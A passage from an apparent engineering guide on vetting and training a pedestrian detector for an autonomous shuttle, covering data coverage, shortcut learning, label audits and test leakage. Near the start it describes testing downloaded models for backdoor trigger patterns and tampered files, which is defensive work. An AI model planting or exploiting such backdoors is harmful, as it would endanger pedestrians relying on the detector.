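| 8. Final form | Train the model further, compress it, then repeat step 7 and test all 54 combinations. | Any combination falls below 90%, or any pattern fails as in step 7. |

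A named person then approves the model, and the team adds the model to its bill of materials. Every later version from the publisher goes through all the same steps. The shuttle's software must never fetch an update by itself, because in the November attack a harmful second version followed a harmless first one.

Step 1 deserves extra time because much of what follows depends on it. Likes, downloads and a place on the trending list are no evidence, as the May case showed. The model's stated ancestry, which Ma and colleagues had to trace largely from users' own descriptions, is weak evidence. The team can sometimes check such a claim. If a publisher says it retrained only the last layers of a well-known model, the numbers in the earlier layers should match the original exactly, but it is simpler to start from the original.

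Step 7 needs a plain patch for comparison because covering part of a person with anything makes detection harder. Suppose the team takes 50 images in which the detector finds the pedestrian and adds the same pattern to each. If the detector then misses 40 of the pedestrians, but only three when a grey patch covers the same area, the pattern itself must be causing most of the misses, and the team rejects the model. The team should test objects that people really carry or wear, such as umbrellas, printed bags and reflective vests, along with whatever the reconstruction tool suggests. A model can fail this test because of a backdoor or an ordinary weakness. The team does not need to find out which, because a shuttle that overlooks people with a certain bag is unsafe either way.

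Rejection should normally be final. Some tools can repair a suspicious file, and the researcher behind the November scan offers one that removes hidden bytes and rebuilds the model with identical weights. That may be enough for a hobbyist's download, but not for the shuttle, because anyone who hid a program in the file could also have altered the weights, and the rebuilt file would keep those alterations. If the mismatch is innocent, such as a hash that the publisher forgot to update, it is worth contacting the publisher and starting again at step 1.

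### When to train from scratch

If no public model passes, or the team does not want to depend on a stranger's weights, it can train its own model from random starting values. Suppose the detector needs 100,000 labelled images if it starts from a public model and 400,000 if it starts from random values. At 50 pence to collect and label each image, the extra 300,000 would cost £150,000, not counting the additional computing time. Rare scenes cost much more than average, so a smaller budget would leave the detector with fewer examples of the people it most needs to recognise. A detector trained from scratch on too little data could be more dangerous than one with a small chance of containing a backdoor.

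Training from scratch also shifts the risk to the team's own data, because the team would have 300,000 more images to guard against poisoning. The expense makes sense if the team can control those images better than it could vet a publisher, for example because they all come from its own cameras and its own employees label them. The team can reduce the cost of labelling by first training the model to learn general features from unlabelled shuttle footage, then using labels only in the final stage.

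The case for paying is strongest if the detector alone decides whether the shuttle brakes, somebody has a plausible motive to attack it, and the publishers of the only suitable public models will not say how they trained them. If a separate sensor can stop the shuttle without the detector, and a known institution has released a model with its training data and signed files, the team would probably protect pedestrians better by spending the £150,000 on data on wheelchair users in night fog.

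## Measuring whether the data covers the operating conditions

The shuttle's team needs to know what its dataset lacks before it spends money on images of wheelchair users in night fog. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it has to work. Coverage describes how much of that domain the dataset contains and which combinations of conditions it includes.

A dataset can include fog and wheelchair users and still show every wheelchair user in sunshine. It covers both conditions but not their combination. If the team adds one foggy image of a wheelchair user to 100,000 others, the combination is present, but in too small a proportion to teach a model much. The team therefore has to check conditions, combinations and proportions separately. In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson treat combinations as part of completeness, which compares the data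 with the operating domain. They use balance to mean only the proportions within the dataset.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the team sorts its recordings by the four factors in its data requirements: light, weather, type of pedestrian and visibility. These have 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 values, and all 11 appear in the recordings. The team then takes the factors two at a time. Light and weather can combine in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, and light and visibility in 3 × 2 = 6. Across all the pairs of factors, there are 45 pairs of values.

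| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | 9 | 9 | – |
| Light and pedestrian | 9 | 7 | Child at night; wheelchair user at night |
| Light and visibility | 6 | 6 | – |
| Weather and pedestrian | 9 | 8 | Wheelchair user in fog |
| Weather and visibility | 6 | 5 | Partly hidden person in fog |
| Pedestrian and visibility | 6 | 6 | – |
| Total | 45 | 41 | 4 |

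The dataset contains 41 of the 45 pairs, so its pairwise coverage is 91%. The same calculation works for combinations of any size, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, call *t*-way combinations:

t-way coverage = valid t-way combinations in the dataset / valid t-way combinations in the domain

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) still defines the measure this way. The measure came from software testing, where *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012) applied it to any set of tests, including sets not designed for coverage, so it suits data that a team already has.

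The word "valid" matters because some combinations can't occur. Adding low sun (yes or no) as a fifth factor would create 22 more pairs, for a total of 67. Low sun at night is impossible, so the team would divide by 66 rather than 67.

### Whether to stop at pairs

The shuttle's four factors also give 81 triples, such as a wheelchair user at night in fog. Any triple that contains a missing pair is also missing, so the four gaps in the table rule out 19 triples. Three-way coverage is therefore at most 62 out of 81, or 77%, and the dataset can contain at most 33 of the 54 full combinations, or 61%. The same dataset can have a coverage of 100%, 91%, 77% or 61%, depending on the size of combination counted, so a supplier who quotes a percentage should state that size.

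The argument for stopping at pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. Checking pairs also takes less work, since twenty factors with three values each have 1,710 pairs of values, compared with 30,780 triples and about 3.5 billion full combinations.

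However, a dataset can contain every pair and still miss most of the domain. The nine scenes below contain all 45 of the shuttle's pairs. Pedestrians are in full view unless otherwise noted.

| | Dry | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Adult, partly hidden | Child | Wheelchair user |
| Dusk | Child | Wheelchair user, partly hidden | Adult |
| Night | Wheelchair user | Adult | Child, partly hidden |

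Pairwise coverage is 100%, but the scenes include only 36 of the 81 triples and nine of the 54 full combinations. They include a wheelchair user in fog and another at night, but none in fog at night. Dim light and headlight beams scattered by the fog may together hide a person whom the detector would find in either condition alone.

The evidence from software testing also applies poorly to machine learning. A fault in conventional code usually appears every time a particular combination of inputs occurs, so one test can reveal it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns through repetition, so one appearance of a combination in the training data may have no effect on it. For example, a single image of a partly hidden wheelchair user in night fog contains three of the shuttle's four missing pairs. Adding it would raise pairwise coverage from 91% to 98%, but might not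 change the model's behaviour.

With only 54 combinations, the team can require a minimum share of each. If it later adds a dozen factors, it could check pairs of values across all the factors and check full combinations only for the factors most likely to interact, such as light, weather and type of pedestrian.

### When the number of combinations explodes

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid collisions. They divided the height difference between two aircraft into 100 bins, the climb rate into 32 and the time until closest approach into 60, giving 192,000 combinations.

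They then removed combinations that they considered unable to lead to a collision. With six seconds left, an aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of 320 feet. The researchers count anything within 100 feet as a near-collision, so they dropped every state in which the aircraft were more than 420 feet apart at that moment. They also dropped states in which the aircraft were moving apart, leaving 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data contained 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. Nobody had planned those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The program also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

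Excluding states in which the aircraft are moving apart is questionable, because those states are harmless only if the system works. A wrong instruction could send the aircraft back towards each other. The shuttle's team should exclude conditions that can't occur, such as low sun at night, but keep situations that merely look safe.

The width of the bins also affects the result. If "fog" includes everything from thin haze to the thick fog at the harbour, a dataset with only haze counts as covering it. Narrower bins would expose the gap, but they multiply the number of combinations. Stefani and colleagues suggest using the narrowest bins where a small change in conditions most affects safety. For the shuttle, that is fog that starts to hide people 10 to 20 metres away.

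### Comparing proportions with the real world

To check proportions, the team needs to know how often each condition occurs where the shuttle will run. Weather records give the hours of fog, but people may stay at home in fog, so the team should count encounters on the route. It can then compare the two sets of proportions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

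Here P(x) is the share of condition x on the route, Q(x) is its share in the dataset, and the sum runs over all conditions. The result is zero if all the shares match, and grows as they differ more.

| Weather | Route, P | Dataset, Q | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 80% | −0.093 |
| Rain | 25% | 19% | 0.069 |
| Fog | 5% | 1% | 0.080 |
| Sum | | | 0.056 |

European aviation guidance calls for representative data but sets no limit for such measures. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale on which anything below 0.05 is excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 is good and 0.5 or more is a fail. The shuttle's 0.056 would count as good, although the dataset has only a fifth of the fog it needs. Fog is rare, so even a severe shortage adds little to the total. The team should therefore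 check each row as well as the total.

The result also depends on technical choices. The measure is not symmetrical, so swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.039, which is rated excellent. If the dataset has no fog at all, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, so the researchers give each empty bin a share of one in a million. With that floor, a shuttle dataset that was 81% dry and 19% rainy would score 0.51, a fail. Raising the floor to one in 100,000 would lower the score to 0.39, which is rated "poor".

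A better-known alternative, the chi-squared test, checks whether chance could explain the difference between two sets of proportions. It becomes too strict for large datasets. If the shuttle's data were 70.3% dry, 24.8% rain and 4.9% fog, it would pass at the usual 5% significance level with 100,000 independent samples and fail with 200,000, although the difference from the route's proportions would not matter in either case. The test also assumes that samples are independent, and video frames aren't, because dozens can show the same person.

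The chi-squared result grows with the sample size, so Stefani and colleagues convert it into Cramér's V, which does not. In their aircraft data, the height differences filled about 90% of the bins. The KL divergence from the expected distribution was 1.04, which fails, but Cramér's V was 0.17, which they rate as good. They require both measures to pass, so the data failed overall. The expected distribution was itself an expert's assumption, so the failure may lie in the assumption as well as in the data. A team should choose its measures, floor and limits before it calculates anything, so that it can't pick whichever result it likes.

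They also compare one factor at a time, so a dataset can match the route on weather and on pedestrians but still have no images of wheelchair users in fog. The researchers check proportions first and combinations afterwards. Checking combinations first seems better when a team only adds data, because new images change the proportions but can't remove a combination that is already present.

### Turning images into factors

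A table of aircraft heights already contains the factors whose coverage is being measured, but a camera image contains only pixels. Comparing pixels would mostly show that no two images are alike, so someone has to record what each image shows, such as a child at dusk. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) suggests using metadata instead of features that a model learns for itself. The shuttle's team can get the lighting from the time and date, the weather from a nearby station, and the type of pedestrian from an annotator. Errors in any of these will make the coverage figure less accurate.

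The usefulness of the measure can depend on which factors are chosen. Cody and colleagues trained a model on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They first used three factors, which were the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, and how bright the image was. Rotation hardly changes any of these, so coverage did not correlate with errors. They then added a fourth factor using an autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a few numbers. They divided the range of those numbers into 25 regions, and the new factor was the region each image fell in.

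Checking images for pairs absent from the training data helped identify the difficult ones. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the model was right for 49% of the images whose pairs all appeared in its training data, and for 18% of those with at least one new pair. But the overall share of new pairs gave little warning of falling accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% for all rotations, while accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90 degrees. A low share of new pairs therefore does not guarantee that a model will work on new data.

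Lanus and Freeman describe a way to test which factors matter. Engineers leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model, and see whether it does worse on images with that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false detections, while the steepest camera angle affected neither. Each test requires training another model, so the shuttle's team would use it only for factors it is unsure about.

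### Shortcuts

A model can also learn a shortcut, something that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a shortcut in a set of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

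A model trained to detect pneumonia on images from the Mount Sinai and NIH hospital systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital system alone scored 0.861. Another model could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of these images.

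To test the explanation, the researchers drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both halves had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the first two systems. When one half had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on images from those two systems but did not improve in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain, and other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

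Pairwise coverage would not have revealed this shortcut. Both hospital systems had patients with and without pneumonia, so all four pairs of hospital and diagnosis were present. But the proportion of patients with pneumonia differed between the systems, which is why a team should compare how often each answer occurs under each condition.

Researchers have since found many more shortcuts. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains that models detecting a collapsed lung come to rely on chest drains because many images in popular datasets show patients after treatment, when the drain is already in place. Such a model could miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports models that lost half of their predictive performance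 on X-rays from other hospitals.

Models can learn shortcuts from cues that humans cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites models that do this and proposes a method for finding the parts of an image that a shortcut involves. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate real signs of disease from several accidental correlations at once, and reports success on three medical datasets. Neither method has been shown to work on a pedestrian detector.

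The shuttle's detector might use the film company's machine-made fog as a shortcut for recognising wheelchair users, because all 12,000 of the company's images show one. The team can check for this as Zech did, by training a small model to tell the film company's images from its own. If the small model can do this easily, the detector can pick up the same clues. Ordering more images of the same streets in the same fog, with nobody in them, would make those clues less useful.

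### Real frequencies and rare dangers

The shuttle's training data deliberately contains a larger share of the rarest combinations than the route does, because each of the 54 combinations must make up at least 1% of the data. These minimums take up 54% of the data, and the other 46% can follow the proportions on the route. The team should compare the finished dataset with this planned mixture, because comparing it with the route would show a mismatch that the team created on purpose.

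Extra examples can distort the detector's scores. Suppose half of the training scenes contain a person, but only one scene in 50 on the route does. If the detector learns the training proportions, a score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a training scene contains a person. The overall odds of a person are 49 times lower on the route, so the same score there corresponds to odds of 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16%. A team that set its braking threshold using the training proportions would get many more needless stops than it expected.

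The team could adjust the detector's scores to match how often each combination occurs on the route, but the detector would then need stronger evidence to report a wheelchair user at night than an adult at noon, because fewer wheelchair users are out at night. Accepting some needless stops is safer, since missing a person is much worse. The team can count false alarms on recordings that match the route's proportions and check the detection rate separately in each of the 54 combinations.

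The benefit of a given mixture is hard to predict. In a pilot study of simpler machine-learning methods on one public dataset, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven combinations sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. Repeating the same few images of rare cases is a poor remedy because, as Reis and colleagues warn, it can make a model worse.

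### What artificial data can fill

Augmentation makes new samples by altering existing ones, for example by darkening or blurring them. Synthetic data comes from a simulator or a generative model. Either could, in theory, fill the shuttle's four missing pairs within a day.

Darkening a daytime image doesn't add headlight glare or reflections on a wet road, and the image still shows the same person on the same street. Darkened images may help the detector cope with dim images, but they are weak evidence that the dataset covers night-time conditions. A simulator can add the glare and a different person if its programmers have modelled both well enough.

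Recent assessments differ on how well synthetic data covers rare events, but they are compatible. Abbaspour and colleagues write that synthetic data can supply rare and hazardous scenes in large numbers. They mention Adver-City, a dataset that uses a simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Reis and colleagues rate both simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, and real recordings as only somewhat better, though these ratings are judgments rather than experimental results. Both views can be right because a simulator can produce thousands of versions of a danger that somebody has described but is unlikely to produce one that nobody thought of, while street cameras occasionally record such unforeseen dangers.

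Artificial data can also create new shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of chest X-rays, warns that a model may learn to recognise the image processing if it differs between classes. If every night image of a wheelchair user is a darkened copy and every night image of an empty street is real, the detector may learn to identify wheelchair users by the traces the darkening program leaves, so the team should darken daytime images of empty streets too.

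It should also report real and artificial coverage separately. If simulated scenes fill three of the four missing pairs, it should state that 41 pairs have real data, three have only simulated data and one has none. A single figure of 98% would not show that three of the covered pairs have no real camera recordings.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All these measures depend on a list of conditions, and nobody can write a complete one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. In the X-ray study, the researchers removed several known differences between their sources, including large age gaps, and cropped the images to the lungs. The models still found something specific to the source, and the researchers could only guess what it was. Likewise, the shuttle's data could cover all 54 combinations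 and the shuttle could still fail to detect someone on a scooter.

The team can at least measure how often its list falls short. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage from earlier work on automated vehicles. The first is how much of the operating domain the recordings cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving the list of categories covers. To measure the second, the team could watch 1,000 randomly chosen encounters on the route and count those with a person who doesn't fit the list, such as a scooter rider, someone carrying a ladder or a child in a costume. If there are 40, the list covers 96% of encounters.

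The team can also use those 40 people to estimate how often the shuttle will meet a kind of person it has no data on. By the Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. If 12 kinds appeared only once, the chance is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. With 500 encounters a year, the shuttle would meet around six people annually of a kind missing from all 1,000 clips. The estimate assumes that next year's encounters will resemble this year's, and it leaves out differences that the people watching the clips don't notice.

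The detector may still find many of those six people, because an unfamiliar costume doesn't necessarily cause a miss. The team can find out which kinds matter by testing the detector on the 40 clips and adding a category wherever it fails. It can also shorten the list by restricting the route, for example to avoid the street outside a theatre. For the remaining cases, the shuttle needs protection that doesn't rely on the detector. The objection is therefore right about the wording of the claim, because the team can say that its data covers 54 listed combinations but not that it covers the street.

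## Checking labels and measurements

The shuttle's coverage figures and tests both rely on labels, so the team has to check those labels, along with the images and measurements they describe.

### How labels are made

Errors can enter at every stage of labelling. The process usually starts with written instructions. A team trains people to follow them, gives each person a batch of images, and has someone else review some of the labels.

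People can't agree on what counts as an error if the labelling instructions are vague. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people search 1,497 street images from the KITTI driving dataset for pedestrians. The original labels marked 896. The search found between 42 and 683 more, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian could be and still count, and on whether the count included areas that KITTI marks as "don't care". The shuttle's instructions should settle such cases, for example by requiring a box around anyone within 20 metres, however little of the person is visible.

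The wording of the question also affects how many errors labellers make. Asking them "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors. Asking first whether the object was a real human, and then what the person was doing, led to fewer errors but took 57 seconds of work per box instead of 38.

Other mistakes come from labellers who are tired or lack the right training. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* describes a second review of eye photographs where a model disagreed with the human labels. Labellers had marked 880 of the disputed images as diabetic eye disease, but the review found that 560 of these were negative. Among the wrongly marked eyes with no sign of the disease, 28.5% were severely short-sighted, which suggests a lack of training, and 22% looked normal, which suggests a lapse of attention.

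Developers can also have a model label the images first and ask people to correct the labels, as in the driving-data pipelines that Abbaspour and colleagues describe. However, people may simply accept the model's labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared answers given with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised the share of answers that chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect for KITTI's street scenes. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), which used a language model to correct labels for chest scans, warns that such labels may introduce their own bias.

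### Faults in the images and measurements

A sample can be wrong even if the labeller makes no mistakes, because the measurements in it can be wrong. Suppose the shuttle's position sensor helps to place the boxes, but its clock runs 0.2 seconds behind the camera's. At 5 metres a second, the shuttle moves a metre in that time, so the boxes are in the wrong place. A knock to the camera or a slow loss of calibration can also misplace them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend collecting data with several sensors in different places, so that a drift in one of them stands out.

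Preprocessing bugs can damage thousands of samples at once. If a program shrinks images from 1,920 to 960 pixels wide but doesn't adjust the coordinates of the bounding boxes, a person in the middle of the picture gets a box at its right-hand edge. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* found similar faults in a dataset of knee fractures from 186 patients. For four patients, the label in the image file differed from the one in the spreadsheet, and two of the outlines had different dimensions from their X-rays. A program can find these faults without medical knowledge by comparing the files.

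The shuttle's team can send an artificial image with a box at a known position through its preprocessing and check where the box ends up. It should also draw the label boxes on a few hundred preprocessed images and look at them. To catch camera faults, it can photograph the same printed pattern every morning.

A label can be correct about the scene but not match the image it is paired with. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong annotations in KITTI test data, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. Another sensor may have detected these objects, but a model that receives only the camera image can't learn anything from such a box.

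### Random and systematic errors

Errors can be random, affecting any sample, or systematic, recurring under particular circumstances. Labellers make a systematic error when they regularly overlook people in dark clothes at night.

Repetition reduces random errors. If five labellers each get 10% of images wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong for about 0.9%. But if their instructions tell all five to ignore half-hidden people, they will all make the same error and the vote will not correct it.

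Systematic labelling errors are worse for safety than random ones because the test may not reveal them. When errors are random, a good detector's output differs from the wrong labels, so its score falls and the team has a reason to investigate. But if labellers consistently overlook people in dark clothes, the detector learns to treat those people as background. If the same labellers prepared the test data, the test counts these misses as correct. An attacker can produce the same effect by mislabelling one combination of attributes.

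Hospital data contains errors of this kind. People who compile large X-ray collections often use a program to extract labels from doctors' written reports. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared such labels for an enlarged heart with experts' readings of the images. The two often disagreed, mainly because of what doctors chose to report, so a program that read the reports more accurately would not solve the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models learn to repeat the mistakes in their dataset.

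### Confident learning

Nobody can afford to recheck every label in a large dataset. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out in full, uses a model's predictions to decide which labels people should check first:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three and have it predict the fourth, then rotate until every sample has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
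2. Set a confidence threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on samples with that label.
3. For each sample, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. Count how often this likely class differs from the label, for each pair of classes.
5. Have people review the suspects, starting with those where the model most strongly favours another class.

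Here is an invented example with eight images of people.

| Image | Label | Probability of adult | Probability of child | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adult | 95% | 5% | Adult |
| B | Adult | 90% | 10% | Adult |
| C | Adult | 85% | 15% | Adult |
| D | Adult | 52% | 48% | **Child** |
| E | Child | 30% | 70% | Child |
| F | Child | 45% | 55% | Child |
| G | Child | 54% | 46% | Child |
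| H | Child | 90% | 10% | **Adult** |

The threshold for adults is the average of 95%, 90%, 85% and 52%, or 80.5%. For children it is the average of 70%, 55%, 46% and 10%, or about 45.3%. One of the four images labelled "adult" probably shows a child, and one of the four labelled "child" probably shows an adult. Reviewers would look at H first, then D.

The model generally gives lower confidence scores for children, so 48% is a high score for a child. D is therefore a suspect, even though its score for "adult" is slightly higher. For the same reason, G is not a suspect. If the team flagged every disagreement between model and label, it would flag G and miss D.

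Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In the shuttle's data, that chance probably also depends on fog and darkness. If a model has learned a systematic labelling error, its predictions will match the wrong labels, so the method will not flag them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that, on a set of small photographs, the errors flagged by confident learning did not match those that people recognised.

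### An audit of ten test sets

In the best-known use of the method, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied it to ten datasets that researchers widely used to compare models. Five paid workers then checked each label the method flagged, or a random sample of the flagged labels in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

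| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
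| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average was 3.3%, which is a minimum because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. Experts later checked a sample of ImageNet's unflagged labels and judged 16% of them wrong, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%. However, for more than half of that 16%, both the given label and the model's suggestion applied to the image. Only 3.2% of the sampled images clearly belonged to the suggested class instead.

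Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 models ranked on ImageNet as a whole. But on the images whose labels the reviewers had corrected, the model ranked first by the old labels fell to 29th, and the one ranked last rose to first. This may be because larger models were better at learning the labellers' habits.

### Newer audits of driving and medical data

In object detection, the most common error is a missing label. Penquitt et al. (2026) had people relabel KITTI and three other datasets, searching for overlooked objects in several rounds and collecting at least 11 opinions on each object. In KITTI, the number of missing objects was 57.4% of the number of original labels. This fell to 2.4% when counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which labellers largely agreed. Another 5.5% had badly placed boxes and 1.2% had the wrong class.

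The new labels sharply changed detectors' scores. The score of one detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100, while a general-purpose detector's score rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The first detector had probably learned to ignore what the original labellers ignored. But part of the fall comes from a change in the task, because the new labels include areas that KITTI's compilers had deliberately left out.

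Confident learning in its basic form checks only existing labels, so it cannot find a person in an image who was never given a box. To find missing labels, a team can review objects that a detector reports but nobody labelled. Penquitt and colleagues found that sorting these objects by the detector's confidence worked better than three specialised methods. At its best setting on Cityscapes, another street dataset, sorting by confidence found only 44% of the errors, and 72% of its suggestions were false alarms.

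An audit needs a random sample of labels as well as the suspect ones, because a review limited to disagreements with the model also misses the errors that the model shares with the labellers. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* included agreements in its audit of images of the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists re-examined 44 images on which the model and the labels disagreed, mixed with 40 on which they agreed. They overturned nine labels in the first group, but they also rejected the original label for five of the 20 images that were negative according to both the model and the labels.

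### Why agreement does not prove truth

Teams often judge label quality by having two people label the same samples. Suppose two labellers view 1,000 clips. Both see a person in 70 and nobody in 870, and in the other 60 only one of them sees a person, 30 each. They agree on 94% of the clips, but mostly because so many clips are empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

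κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller reports a person in 10% of clips. By chance, both would say "person" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of clips and "nobody" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A low kappa indicates that the team's instructions are unclear or the images are hard to judge, but labels can still be wrong when kappa is high. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 tissue images, and the kappa between their judgments and the original labels was 0.82. Even so, errors were more common in some tissue types than in others, and in one example both experts recognised mucus in an image labelled as connective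 tissue.

Experts can also agree on the wrong answer if the image lacks the evidence they need. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) notes that nobody confirmed the diagnoses in Fitzpatrick17k, a large collection of skin photographs, with a tissue sample. Agreement among dermatologists about a photograph would not replace that test.

How experts resolve disagreements over labels also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model for eye disease had 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. When only one specialist notices something, adjudication gives the others a chance to look again, whereas a vote discards that specialist's label.

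### An audit for the shuttle

A firm offers the shuttle's operator a finished detector and claims that it misses only 0.5% of people. The evidence is a test on 10,000 half-second clips, 5,000 labelled "person" and 5,000 labelled "nobody". The detector missed 25 of the clips labelled "person".

The team draws 500 clips at random, and its experts find 15 wrong labels, or 3%. Another sample would give a slightly different number, so the team uses Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages, to calculate a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. In all 15 cases, the labeller had overlooked someone.

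At 3%, about 300 of the 10,000 clips contain a person whom nobody labelled. If the detector found all 300, its true miss rate is 25 out of 5,300, or slightly under 0.5%. If it missed all of them, as the labellers did, the rate is 325 out of 5,300, or 6.1%. Even at the lower end of the interval, with 180 mislabelled clips, the miss rate could be as high as 4%. The firm cannot tell from its test which case is true, so the test doesn't establish the claim. Testing on more clips with labels of the same quality would not help.

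The opposite error would also distort the result. If 300 of the clips labelled "person" had shown only posters and bins, a perfect detector would have had a measured miss rate of 6%. A measured miss rate of 0.5% would then mean that the detector had wrongly detected a person in at least 275 of those clips.

The team now asks two independent experts to relabel all the clips without seeing the old labels, the detector's output or each other's answers. The first finds 240 overlooked people and the second finds 250, with 200 on both lists, so together they find 290. The detector missed 140 of these, so its miss rate is (25 + 140) / 5,290, or 3.1%, about six times the claimed rate.

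The overlap also gives an estimate of how many people both experts missed. The second expert found 200 of the first one's 240, or 5/6. If the second expert's 250 are the same share of all the overlooked people, there are 250 ÷ (5/6) = 300 in total. The two lists contain 290 different people, so ten are on neither. The estimate will be too low if the same people are hard for both experts to see, for example because of thick fog.

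The experts' labels are good enough to reject the claim, but confirming a miss rate of 0.5% would take labels with an error rate far below 0.5%. To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the team would have to check about 3,000 random labels and find no errors. The 500 clips also give only about nine labels per combination, far short of the 200 in the team's data requirements. Even a check of 200 labels is coarse, because a combination that just passes, with four wrong labels, could still have 5% of all its labels wrong. For people whom even experts can't see in the recording, the team can film actors at measured positions, so that the label comes from the plan of the scene instead of the image.

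## Setting aside test data that can be trusted

Even with accurate labels, a test is unreliable if the detector was trained on the test images or on very similar ones, because it can score well by memorising people and places instead of recognising new ones.

Engineers call this problem leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a false link between a model's inputs and the right answers, caused by data collection, sampling or processing. The link is missing in real use, so the model does worse there than its test score suggests.

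### Splitting by drive, place and person

Suppose the shuttle approaches a woman in a red coat, and its camera takes 20 pictures of her in two seconds. If the team randomly puts 70% of its images into training and the rest into testing, about 14 pictures of her go into training and six into the test. The detector can then find her in the test by recognizing her coat or the hedge behind her. For any one of the test pictures, the chance that none of the other 19 went into training is less than one in a billion.

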